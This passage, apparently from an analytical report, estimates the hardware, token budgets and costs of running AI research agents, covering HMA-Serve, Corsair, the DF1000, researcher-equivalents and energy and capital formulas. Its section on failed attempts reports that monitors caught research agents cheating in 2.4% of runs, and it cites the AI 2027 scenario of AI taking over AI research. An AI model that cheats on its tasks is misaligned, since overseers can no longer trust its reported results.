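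Zhang and colleagues had only simulated a GDDR chip for prefill. In June 2026, Wei and colleagues tested the idea on real hardware with a system called HMA-Serve. It uses four Blackhole p150b cards from the chip company Tenstorrent for prefill and one A100 for decode. The cards use GDDR and cost about $1,300 each. A request passes through the system as follows:

1. The Tenstorrent cards process the input layer by layer, using 8-bit numbers.
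2. As soon as a layer is finished, the cards send its part of the KV cache to the A100 while they work on the next layer.
3. The A100 stores the cache in the Tenstorrent format and converts it to 16-bit numbers only when it needs them.
4. The A100 produces the output tokens with 16-bit arithmetic, so that small errors don't build up over a long answer.

The baseline was a pair of A100s, one for prefill and one for decode. Wei and colleagues measured how many requests per second each system could serve with at least 90% meeting fixed limits on delay. For the comparison per dollar, they priced a Tenstorrent card at a twelfth of an A100, so HMA-Serve's chips cost a third less than the two A100s.

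| Model | Input / output tokens | Requests served, relative to two A100s | Requests served per dollar, relative to two A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 512 / 512 | 0.5× | 0.8× |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 / 384 | 2.3× | 3.5× |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 / 256 | 3.2× | 4.8× |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 / 64 | 1.85× | 3.0× |

HMA-Serve lost with the smallest model because one A100 processes a short input faster than the four cards do. In the other tests, a single A100 couldn't keep up with the prefill work.

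Not all of the gain comes from the memory. The Tenstorrent cards used 8-bit numbers for prefill, while the A100s used 16-bit ones. In a separate test, using 8-bit numbers alone made prefill up to 1.5 times as fast. Wei and colleagues also tested the same mix of hardware with each request running entirely on one type of chip. With the largest model, HMA-Serve served only 1.1 times as many requests as that setup. The cost comparison covers only the chips, not servers, network or electricity.

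The longest input in these tests was 4,096 tokens, compared with a median of 96,300 in the records of coding agents. In a separate test of prefill speed, the four cards were faster than an A100 on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens and slightly slower from 16,000. Moving the cache should be manageable even for long inputs. At the network speed Wei and colleagues measured, the reference model's 7-gigabyte cache would take about 0.6 seconds to move, and most of the transfer could happen during prefill. Fitting the model in the cards' memory would be harder, since a model with only 14 billion weights already needed two cards.

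In 2025 Nvidia announced its own prefill processor, Rubin CPX, which used GDDR instead of HBM. According to xpu.pub, the chip was missing from the roadmaps at Nvidia's 2026 conference. At the conference, Nvidia presented the Groq-based racks, which speed up decode. The reason for the change is unclear, and the chip's absence doesn't show that GDDR failed technically. But Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, no longer has an announced GDDR product for prefill.

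### Fast and slow memory on one card

Corsair, a card from the American start-up d-Matrix, has 2 gigabytes of fast memory with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, and up to 256 gigabytes of slower "capacity memory", according to its product brief (d-Matrix, 2024). The fast memory is part of the arithmetic circuits, so the weights hardly have to move. The card has eight small dies. It can draw up to 600 watts, according to Joshi in *D-Matrix Samples AI Chiplet*.

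A server with eight Corsair cards has 16 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a model with about 32 billion 4-bit weights if the caches are stored elsewhere. The reference model's weights would need 250 cards, drawing up to 150 kilowatts. Groq 3 requires four times as many units, but each Corsair card contains eight dies.

The same server's slower memory totals 2,048 gigabytes, a third more than eight B200s have. If it performs like the LPDDR5 in the table, the server could read at most about 6.5 terabytes per second from it. One step for 128 sessions would then take about 210 milliseconds, and each user would get about 5 tokens per second instead of 47. Corsair therefore offers either high speed for small models or large capacity at low speed, but a trillion-weight model with long contexts needs both high speed and large capacity.

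### The DF1000

The DF1000 comes closest to combining an older node with memory fast enough for large models. The Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin presented it in July 2026 as a 14 nm processor with DRAM bonded on top. The company was founded in May 2024, and its chief executive is the chip researcher Wei Shaojun. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) cites a report that its whole supply chain is Chinese.

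If so, the chip almost certainly avoids EUV in both processor and memory, since China's largest foundry has no EUV machines. It also avoids HBM, but it needs advanced packaging, specifically hybrid bonding between whole wafers of DRAM and logic. 凤凰网's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026) describes the chip as the first Chinese AI chip made this way. Stacked DRAM was in use before the DF1000. TechInsights' *SunLune Technology P3J706-01 (Jasminer X4 ASIC) Stacked Embedded DRAM (SeDRAM) Memory Floorplan* analyses a DRAM die from an earlier chip, the Jasminer X4.

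The table separates the company's specifications and claims from what others have confirmed.

| | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 520 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) | Company specification |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.4 TB/s | Company specification |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 900 GB/s | Company specification |
| Speed on Llama 3 70B | 500 tokens per second | Company claim, without test conditions |
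| Speed on DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20 milliseconds per token | Company claim, without test conditions |
| Memory capacity, power, yield and price | – | Absent from launch reports |
| Shipments | Expected by the end of 2026 | No confirmed delivery reported |
| Independent tests | – | None reported |

Judged by specifications alone, the DF1000 is impressive for a 14 nm chip, with about a quarter of the B200's arithmetic speed and 80% of its memory bandwidth. By the roofline rule, it is memory-bound up to 81 operations per byte, compared with 23.5 for the hypothetical 14 nm chip with HBM.

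That balance suits decode very well. With 128 sessions of 100,000 tokens on the reference model, eight DF1000s would spend about 27 milliseconds each on reading and calculating. The two overlap, so each user would get about 37 tokens per second, compared with 47 from eight B200s. This assumes eight DF1000s can hold the model and all the caches, which is doubtful.

The DF1000's arithmetic speed also needs an explanation. Nvidia's H100 reaches 990 teraFLOPS with an 814 square millimetre die. Logic takes about five times as much area at 16 nm as on the H100's process, so a 16 nm die of the same size would reach only about 190 teraFLOPS, even at the same clock speed. Groq's first chip, made at 14 nm, reached 188 teraFLOPS. Wei Shaojun had earlier claimed 120 teraFLOPS for a design with 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips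 can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. The DF1000 may therefore contain several processor dies, which would raise its cost and power use, or have a much leaner design than a GPU.

### The claim of 500 tokens per second

*China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026) reports that the DF1000 reaches 500 tokens per second on Llama 3 70B, and that internal estimates put it level with or ahead of Nvidia's H200. The report doesn't give the number of users or chips, or the precision of the weights. The chip has to read all 70 billion weights at every step, so its memory bandwidth limits which combinations of these could produce 500 tokens per second.

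| Bits per weight | Weights (GB) | Highest speed for one user on one chip (tokens per second) | Chips needed to read fast enough for 500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 | 46 | 11 |
| 8 | 70 | 91 | 6 |
| 4 | 35 | 183 | 3 |

One chip therefore can't produce 500 tokens per second for one user by ordinary decoding, even with 4-bit weights. Several chips could read the weights fast enough, but they would have to exchange results at every layer. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer on Nvidia hardware, each taking 6.8 microseconds. For the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, that adds up to 2.2 milliseconds of network delay per token, which alone would limit the speed to about 460 tokens per second. Speculative decoding or a faster network could raise that limit.

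The 500 tokens per second are more likely the total for a group of users. One chip with enough memory could reach that total with 11 users at 16 bits per weight or 6 users at 8 bits. The claim is then believable, but it is little help in judging how good the chip is. At that rate, the chip would use only 13% of its advertised arithmetic speed. The estimate for an H100 running gpt-oss-120B with 100 users was 3,300 tokens per second, although that model uses far fewer weights per token.

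The DeepSeek figure is also hard to interpret. At 20 milliseconds per token, each user gets 50 tokens per second. The weights of a DeepSeek model of this kind take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the test probably used many chips. The result would be good if those chips served hundreds of users and poor if they served only a few.

DeepSeek has published its inference software for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, along with figures that put the chip's performance at 30% to 40% of a B200's, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). These figures are better evidence than a manufacturer's because DeepSeek is a customer that runs the chip for large numbers of users.

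### Memory capacity, power and production

The unstated memory capacity matters more than the speed claims. Bonded designs may have far fewer layers of DRAM than an HBM stack. Dongfang Suanxin says its technique provides five times the bandwidth of conventional solutions at the same capacity. An HBM4 stack supplies about 34 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte it holds. If the company was comparing its memory with HBM4, the DF1000 would have only about 38 gigabytes. This is a guess based on a marketing claim, so the table also shows other capacities.

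| Memory per DF1000 (GB) | 24 | 38 | 96 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the reference model's weights | 21 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Chips for the weights and 128 sessions | 59 | 37 | 15 | 8 |

With 192 gigabytes of memory, the DF1000 would be a slightly slower alternative to the B200 for decode. If it had only 38 gigabytes, an operator would need 37 of them to replace eight B200s. The extra chips would also add bandwidth and arithmetic capacity, so users would get their tokens faster, but the system would become more like Groq's, with the number of chips set by memory capacity. According to 凤凰网, Dongfang Suanxin sells the DF1000 in a server with eight cards, a liquid-cooled system with 64 and a cluster with 128.

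The DF1000's power draw is just as uncertain. TweakTown's *China says its homegrown 14nm chips rival NVIDIA's 4nm chips* gives 2 teraFLOPS per watt for Wei Shaojun's earlier design. At that efficiency, a DF1000 would draw 260 watts. But an H100, made on a 4 nm-class process, achieves only 1.4 teraFLOPS per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, and a 16 nm chip needs about three times as much energy per operation. Scaling from the H100 gives about 1,100 watts for the DF1000. Bonded memory and simpler control circuits would reduce that, though probably not by a factor of four. The figure of 2 teraFLOPS per watt may also be for less precise arithmetic. For comparison, AMD's MI325X, which has a similar bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second, has 256 gigabytes of HBM and draws up to 1,000 watts, according to AMD's *Instinct MI325X datasheet*.

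In a speech translated by Geopolitechs, Wei Shaojun said that this kind of chip could cut the energy use of a very large supercomputer by 85% and its cost to 57% of a conventional design's. Both figures are projections for a machine that nobody has built.

Lower yields raise the price of each working chip. If a manufacturer bonds whole wafers, a good processor die can end up under a faulty DRAM die, which may make the finished chip useless. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and the chip had no way to bypass faults, only 64% of the bonded pairs would work. Designers can reduce these losses by adding spare memory cells. Wei Shaojun acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields, as TrendForce reports. He also described limited access to advanced nodes as the ultimate ceiling on the performance of China's chips.

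Reports disagree about whether the DF1000 is already available. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* described it as shipping in July. TrendForce reported that the company said it was ready for mass production and would ship by the end of 2026. No customer seems to have confirmed a delivery by December.

The next chip, the DF2000, would stay at 14 nm but have about twice the arithmetic speed and a bandwidth of 15 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026). Dongfang Suanxin's roadmap puts its launch in the last quarter of 2026. But Wei Shaojun told China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) that the next generation's design would only be complete by the end of the year. The chip must then be manufactured and tested, so customers are unlikely to receive it before 2027.

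## How much inference equals one researcher

How much research a system such as eight DF1000s could do depends on its speed and on how many tokens a day's research takes. A researcher-equivalent is the inference needed to do as much research as one human researcher in the same time, on tasks the model can do. A researcher-day is the inference needed to match one researcher's eight-hour working day on those tasks.

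Analysts estimate how much inference equals one researcher in three ways. They match the rate at which a model generates tokens to the speed of human thought, count the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person a known time, or compare what the model and the person cost for the same result. The estimates can differ more than tenfold.

### Thinking speed and completed tasks

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* combines thinking speed with tokens per task. It first estimates the supply of tokens. In October 2025 OpenAI had inference capacity equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with its GPT-5 model. Usage data suggested about 20 trillion a day, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens again through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the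 model. Epoch AI's final estimate was 19 trillion.

People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. OpenAI's supply of 19 trillion tokens a day would therefore equal the thinking of 80 million people. Epoch AI also made the comparison by task, using data from METR, which evaluates AI models and has timed people on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A researcher's eight-hour day would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's supply would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

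Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The article's summary line, "tens of millions", is higher than this median. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

Thinking speed is the weaker of the two measures because it assumes that a model's token achieves as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest when translating text, but 3 to 33 times as many on the METR tasks.

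### Cost at equal output

An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10, according to Epoch AI. The GPT-5 figure counts only output tokens, although agents process far more input than output. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes a fuller comparison from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. An eight-hour agent run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost $123, while a human expert received about $1,855. For tasks that models already solve, Milkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert work.

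Anthropic has made a similar comparison for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that devise ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. The agents cost about $4 an hour in inference, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. On average, the agents beat the best human proposals after six hours. But each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test and improve it, so the two sides didn't do the same work. The $4 also excludes the cost of the GPUs that train the small models. Anthropic's earlier project, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, cost $22 per agent-hour with training included.

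Employers care most about cost, but it is an unstable measure of hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at 13-fold. Better models, cheaper chips and lower margins can all reduce the price, so price alone doesn't show how much hardware the work used.

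### What agents used in 2026

The most complete record of token use comes from a software project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports that the work took 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of cached input. Cached input is text from an earlier request whose KV cache the operator has kept.

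If the small team were four people working 250 days each, the project would equal 1,000 researcher-days. Each researcher-day would then correspond to about 0.7 million output tokens, 6 million new input tokens and 72 million cached input tokens. Research would probably need more tokens per researcher-day, because a translation with a million automatic checks suits agents unusually well. Sumner also works for Anthropic, and nobody measured how long the human team would have taken.

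Other sources report output per agent or per employee but don't convert it into an equivalent amount of human work. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, ran 16 agents for two weeks, using 2 billion input tokens and producing 140 million output tokens, or about 0.6 million output tokens per agent per day. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's employees average about 1 million a day, while some Apple engineers may spend up to $300, enough for about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allows 57.6 million a month for one AI worker, or 2.9 million per working day. This matches 100 tokens per second throughout office hours, so it reflects a model's speed more than how much output the work needs.

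OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile over $7,000. Willison puts the median in June at about $150. He guesses that it jumped when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which he lists at $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With Bun's mix of input, cached and output tokens, $600 buys about 2.5 million output tokens and $7,000 about 29 million.

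This spending supports people who are still doing research themselves. OpenAI also counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

### Three token budgets

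The low budget below is based on human thinking speed, and the high budget is based on the top of the range for METR's tasks. The middle budget of 2 million output tokens lies between the figures of about 1 million from Bun and Meta and the 2.5 million that OpenAI's median researcher could buy. It is also close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale.

| Millions of tokens per researcher-day | Low | Middle | High |
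|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| New input | 2 | 17 | 70 |
| Cached input | 25 | 200 | 800 |

The input figures assume Bun's ratios of about 9 tokens of new input and 104 of cached input for each token of output. They are less certain than the output figures because the ratio of input to output varies widely between projects. RE-Bench agents read 58 tokens in total for each one they wrote, and Carlini's agents read only 14.

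The middle budget's 200 million cached tokens include repeats, because the system counts an agent's whole earlier context again each time the agent calls a tool and continues. With a context of 100,000 tokens, that total corresponds to about 2,000 requests, each producing about 1,000 tokens of output.

Cached input is cheaper because it needs no prefill. Willison reports that OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens of new input for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.40 per million for cached input. Even so, at GPT-6 Astra's prices, cached input would make up about 44% of the Bun project's bill. The budgets apply to late-2026 models, and a better model might do the same work with fewer tokens.

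### How many researchers the chips could supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell systems could produce. There were about 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs at the end of 2025, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that all of them run Kimi K2.6, which is the same size as the reference model, at no less than 35 tokens per second for each user.

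Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on real hardware. In the best fit, the hardware reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure, which also includes the effect of delays between GPUs, suggests that eight B200s serving 128 long sessions would run well below the best-case 47 tokens per second.

The table applies the middle budget's 2 million output tokens to Epoch AI's results.

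| Input / output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Researcher-days per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 20 billion | 860 million |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | 6 billion | 260 million |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | 500 million | 22 million |

The last row comes closest to the workload of research agents, which have long contexts. It would equal 173 million researcher-days with the low budget and 5.4 million with the high one. But Epoch AI treats each request as a separate exchange, so the hardware must run prefill on all 128,000 input tokens before producing 1,000 tokens of output. In the budgets, only about 8% of the input is new, so agents that reuse their caches could get much more from the same chips.

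All these figures far exceed the roughly 10,000 people who worked at leading AI companies when Epoch AI estimated the number of digital workers. But researchers have to share the chips with every other user, and Epoch AI finds that token supply grows 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about 10-fold.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) makes a similar calculation for a single company. It is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In the first quarter of that year, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run 300,000 copies of a model at 230 tokens per second. By the fourth quarter, it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second.

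A copy running continuously at 230 tokens per second produces about 20 million tokens a day. That equals 83 researcher-days by thinking speed, 10 on the middle budget and 2.5 on the high budget. The 300,000 copies would therefore do the work of 0.7 million to 25 million people, if the model can do the tasks at all.

Dean assumes that the company has designed its own inference chip by then. The chip has as much silicon as 60 H100s, with 100 times an H100's computing power and 200 times its memory bandwidth, so the design favours decode. It uses a 3 nm process and 17.8 terabytes of HBM4e, the generation after HBM4, so making it would require EUV, HBM and advanced packaging. The forecast therefore doesn't support the idea that research agents could run without these technologies.

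The forecast also assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens, about a fifth of the median in the 2026 records of coding agents. But Dean allows about 25 gigabytes of cache per copy, more than three times what the reference model needs for 100,000 tokens. Longer contexts wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of copies if the model stored them as compactly as the reference model does.

### Failed attempts, review and impossible tasks

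A token budget must include failed attempts. If an attempt takes T tokens and succeeds with probability p, each success takes T/p tokens on average, so a 50% success rate doubles the budget. This assumes that recognising a failure takes no extra work. Milkweed notes that on METR's tasks, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would be paid for the same work. That comparison leaves out the unsuccessful runs.

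Most research attempts fail. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each fault, and only one became the final method. The monitoring system also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and those runs were excluded but still used tokens. Bun's total is more realistic than a count of successful runs because it covers all the work before the new code was merged, including checks by two or more AI reviewers for each agent that wrote code.

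Human review reduces the net work an agent does. If a person spends two hours checking an eight-hour researcher-day of an agent's work, the agent saves only six hours, so each researcher-day saved takes a third more tokens. One person could supervise at most four such agents, however many the chips could run. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Bun project needed much less supervision for its size. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, while they did work he judged equal to a team's full year.

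Some tasks remain impossible at any budget. Carlini's agents couldn't produce a part of the compiler that Linux needs to start on some processors, because the code had to fit in 32 kilobytes and theirs took more than 60. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that further training has let models do some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before.

The definition excludes such tasks, so a researcher-equivalent can't always replace a researcher. If a model can do 80% of a project and people do the rest at their usual pace, unlimited inference makes the project at most five times as fast. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the tokens that agents write, and people still choose the research priorities.

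### One fast researcher or many slow ones

A chip that generates tokens ten times as fast gives an operator one faster researcher rather than ten researchers. Ten researchers at the original speed would produce the same number of tokens and could pursue ten separate ideas at once, but the faster one would finish a chain of dependent steps sooner.

A single agent must generate 69 tokens per second to finish the middle budget in eight hours, or 278 to finish the high budget. At 47 tokens per second, the middle budget takes about 12 hours. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, at up to 750 tokens per second, could finish it in about 45 minutes, not counting time for tools and experiments.

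When work doesn't divide easily among agents, better organisation can sometimes replace speed, as Carlini's project shows. The 16 agents made good progress while each had a different failing test to fix. When they began to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. A single agent running 16 times as fast would have avoided this. Carlini instead used an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

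Running each copy faster also reduces a chip's total output. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the forecast's inference chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times as fast in the second case, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. Dean expects companies to choose something in between.

A faster service can be worth the extra cost when a researcher is waiting for the answers. At $150 an hour, a researcher who waits an hour a day for agents loses $150 of working time. A service 14 times as fast would save about $140 of that. OpenAI's median researcher spends $600 a day. If a tenth of that, $60, goes on answers the researcher waits for, it would be worth paying up to about $200 to get them faster.

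Actual price differences would be better evidence. Customers already pay separate rates for four service tiers on OpenAI's main models, according to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*. But tiers can differ in reliability as well as speed, so the value of speed alone is hard to isolate. The shortage of capacity for Ultrafast is clearer evidence that some customers want it.

Stratechery's Ben Thompson expects demand for fast inference to become a small part of the market. He separates "answer inference", where a person wants a quick reply, from "agentic inference", where a computer completes a task alone. Coding agents benefit from speed today because people direct and check them, which he considers temporary. He expects agents that work alone to run adequately with cheaper memory and older processors, and concludes that China already has the hardware it needs for them.

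His argument supports older nodes, but he underestimates how much memory slow agents occupy. On the reference model, a 100,000-token session occupies 7 gigabytes of cache while the agent works. At 47 tokens per second, one session running about half the time can supply a middle-budget researcher-day every day, using 3.5 gigabytes on average. At 5 tokens per second, roughly what d-Matrix's Corsair might manage from its slower memory, the same output takes nearly five sessions running constantly and 32 gigabytes of cache. Slow memory therefore has to be much cheaper per gigabyte than faster memory, but ordinary server memory was not much cheaper in 2026.

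### Experiments as the limit

Faster inference helps little if agents spend their time waiting for experiments. Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, and the agents proposed an average of 166 methods per fault. Each method therefore took an agent at most 87 minutes on average, including about 30 minutes of training. If the other 57 minutes were all spent generating tokens, a chip that generated them ten times as fast would cut the total to 36 minutes, making the agent 2.4 times as fast. Even if token generation were instant, the agent would work less than three times as fast.

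Adding agents doesn't remove this limit either, because each one needs hardware for its experiments. Dean expects experiments to use 35% of the leading company's computing power by the end of 2027, and the agents themselves to use 6%. Dean doesn't give the agents a larger share because additional agents would lack the computing power to test their ideas. OpenAI also says that computing power limits progress, and that this limit may matter more as others disappear.

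The counterargument is that more thinking can make each experiment more useful. Agents can look for bugs before a long run begins, stop a failing run early or test an idea on a smaller model first. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs and solve technical problems. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones used to find them, so small experiments gave useful results for larger models.

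This weakens the objection most for research that small experiments can settle. Some effects may appear only in very large models, and studying those would take a lot of computing power even if the experiments were chosen perfectly. On Dean's figures for late 2027, running the agents takes only about 15% of the computing power used for agents and experiments combined. A chip with fixed weights could handle part of that 15%, but it can't run the training experiments in the rest.

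## Energy and capital for one researcher-equivalent

Inference for one researcher-equivalent costs roughly $4,400 a year on a current Nvidia rack, including the building and electricity. Most alternatives cost the same or up to 50% more. These differences are small enough that a change in the speed each user gets, or in the rental price of GPUs, can reverse the ranking.

### The formulas

The calculation has three steps:

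energy = tokens × joules per token

capital = tokens per second needed × dollars per token per second of capacity

annual cost = capital × annual charge + power × overhead × 8,760 hours × electricity price

Prefill and decode use different amounts of energy and hardware per token, so each needs its own calculation.

A researcher works about 250 days a year. If the hardware runs all year and is busy half the time, the middle token budget needs capacity for 32 output tokens and 270 new input tokens per second. Cached input needs memory but no prefill, as long as the operator keeps the cache.

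The annual charge spreads the price of a purchase over its working life, with interest. At 10% interest, the charge is 32% of the price for hardware that lasts four years and 13% for a building that lasts 15.

An inefficient chip uses more electricity, so it also needs a larger share of the building's cooling, backup power and grid connection. An assumed $12,000 per kilowatt of computing equipment covers the building and these systems, though real projects vary widely. At the 13% charge, that is about $1,580 a year per kilowatt. A kilowatt running all year uses $700 of electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, or $840 with 20% overhead for cooling and other losses. The building and its systems therefore cost nearly twice as much as the electricity, and the total is about $2,420 a year per kilowatt.

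Xie and colleagues estimate that $1 million buys roughly one Cerebras wafer system, 16 Nvidia GPUs with their servers, or 50 Groq 3 chips, so a GPU with its share of the server costs about $62,500. If a GB300 needs 2 kilowatts of equipment power, the formula gives an annual cost of about $24,600, or $2.80 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives similar estimates for the full cost of owning a GB300, at $2.65 an hour in May and $2.36 in July.

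### Measured efficiency on current GPUs

The InferenceX benchmark reports tokens per second per megawatt, including power for cooling and other overhead. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's B200 rose from 300,000 at the model's release in April to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The whole gain came from better software, since the hardware was the same. The higher figure is equivalent to about 2 joules per token, and appears to count input and output tokens together, in a ratio of eight to one.

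At that rate, the middle budget's 19 million uncached tokens would use about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, or 85 cents of electricity. This is a rough check, because the benchmark used contexts of about 9,000 tokens.

Speed per user affects efficiency far more than the software did. The table uses SemiAnalysis' 22 May measurements of the GB300, also running DeepSeek V4 Pro, without speculative decoding. The energy column assumes 2.4 kilowatts per GPU, including overhead.

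| Tokens per second per user | Input and output tokens per second per GPU | Joules per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,608 | 0.2 | $0.07 |
| 27 | 6,182 | 0.4 | $0.12 |
| 36 | 2,036 | 1.2 | $0.36 |
| 50 | 941 | 2.6 | $0.78 |

Tripling the speed makes each token about 11 times as expensive. The last row is the least certain because it lies between two widely separated measurements.

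Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, is more efficient, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that it produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but SemiAnalysis points out that the GB200 results came from 2025 software. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, Rubin's advantage is about twofold at up to 100 tokens per second per user and fourfold at around 200. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis hasn't verified the results.

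NVIDIA claims a gain of up to 30-fold over the GB300 for coding agents at 160 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis has yet to review the result. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* shows a much smaller gain on a DeepSeek R1 benchmark, listing 1.18 million tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2.71 million for 288 GB300s. Each Rubin GPU therefore produces only about 1.75 times as many tokens per second as a GB300, and it also draws more power. The largest gains tend to occur at speeds the GB300 rack can barely reach.

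### Prefill and decode rates for the reference model

SemiAnalysis lists how many GPUs handled prefill and how many handled decode, so the throughput of each phase can be calculated separately. In one test, 24 GB300s ran prefill and 8 ran decode, and together they processed about 354,000 tokens per second. Eight ninths of those were input tokens, so each prefill GPU processed about 13,100 input tokens per second. Two other tests with different numbers of GPUs give 13,500 and 13,600.

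DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, which requires 98 billion operations. The GPUs therefore sustained about half their peak 16-bit speed. Near the end of a 100,000-token context, the reference model needs about 256 billion operations per new token, most of them for attention. At half its peak 16-bit speed, a GB300 could process about 5,000 new input tokens per second at that context length. The estimates for the other chips also assume half of peak 16-bit speed.

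The GB300 decode estimate uses Epoch AI's fitted values of 30% of peak memory bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. At 35 tokens per second per session, each step lasts 29 milliseconds. In the 24 milliseconds left after the delay, a 72-GPU rack can read about 4,100 gigabytes, enough for the reference model's weights and the caches of 510 sessions. The rack therefore produces about 18,000 tokens per second, or 250 per GPU.

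The table gives the inputs for one unit of each option. Values marked "estimated" are analysts' figures or calculations based on them, and values marked "assumed" have no source.

| Option | Price | Equipment power | New input tokens per second | Output tokens per second | Speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $62,500 (estimated) | 2.0 kW (estimated) | 5,000 (from measurements) | 250 (estimated) | 35 |
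| 7 nm chip with the same memory | $62,500 (assumed) | 2.0 kW (assumed) | 2,800 (estimated) | 250 (estimated) | 35 |
| First Groq chip | $2,000 (assumed) | 0.2 kW (assumed) | 370 (from vendor specification) | 6.3 (from vendor claim) | 300 |
| GB300 with a third of a Groq 3 chip | $69,200 (estimated) | 2.2 kW (unconfirmed) | 5,000 (from measurements) | 280 (estimated) | 35 |
| Cerebras wafer | $1 million (estimated) | 25 kW (estimated) | 30,000 (estimated) | 2,900 (from vendor claim) | 750 |
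| DF1000 | Unknown | 1.5 kW (estimated) | 1,000 (from vendor specification) | 180 (from vendor specification) | 35 |

The hypothetical 7 nm chip has a processor the same size as the GB300's, but with 1.8 times fewer arithmetic units because logic takes 1.8 times the area at 7 nm. It decodes at the same speed as the GB300 because memory limits decode speed.

The figure for the first Groq chip assumes 6,070 chips serving 128 sessions. It uses the speed Groq reported for Llama 2 70B, which is much smaller than the reference model, so the reference model could run much more slowly. The assumed $2,000 per chip includes its share of the server and network.

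The Groq 3 row combines 3,072 GPUs with 1,024 Groq chips, so Groq chips make up 25% of the total, the share Nvidia's chief executive described as the upper limit. The Groq chips hold the experts, so the GPUs read little more than the caches. The estimate again assumes Groq's chips can store 4-bit weights.

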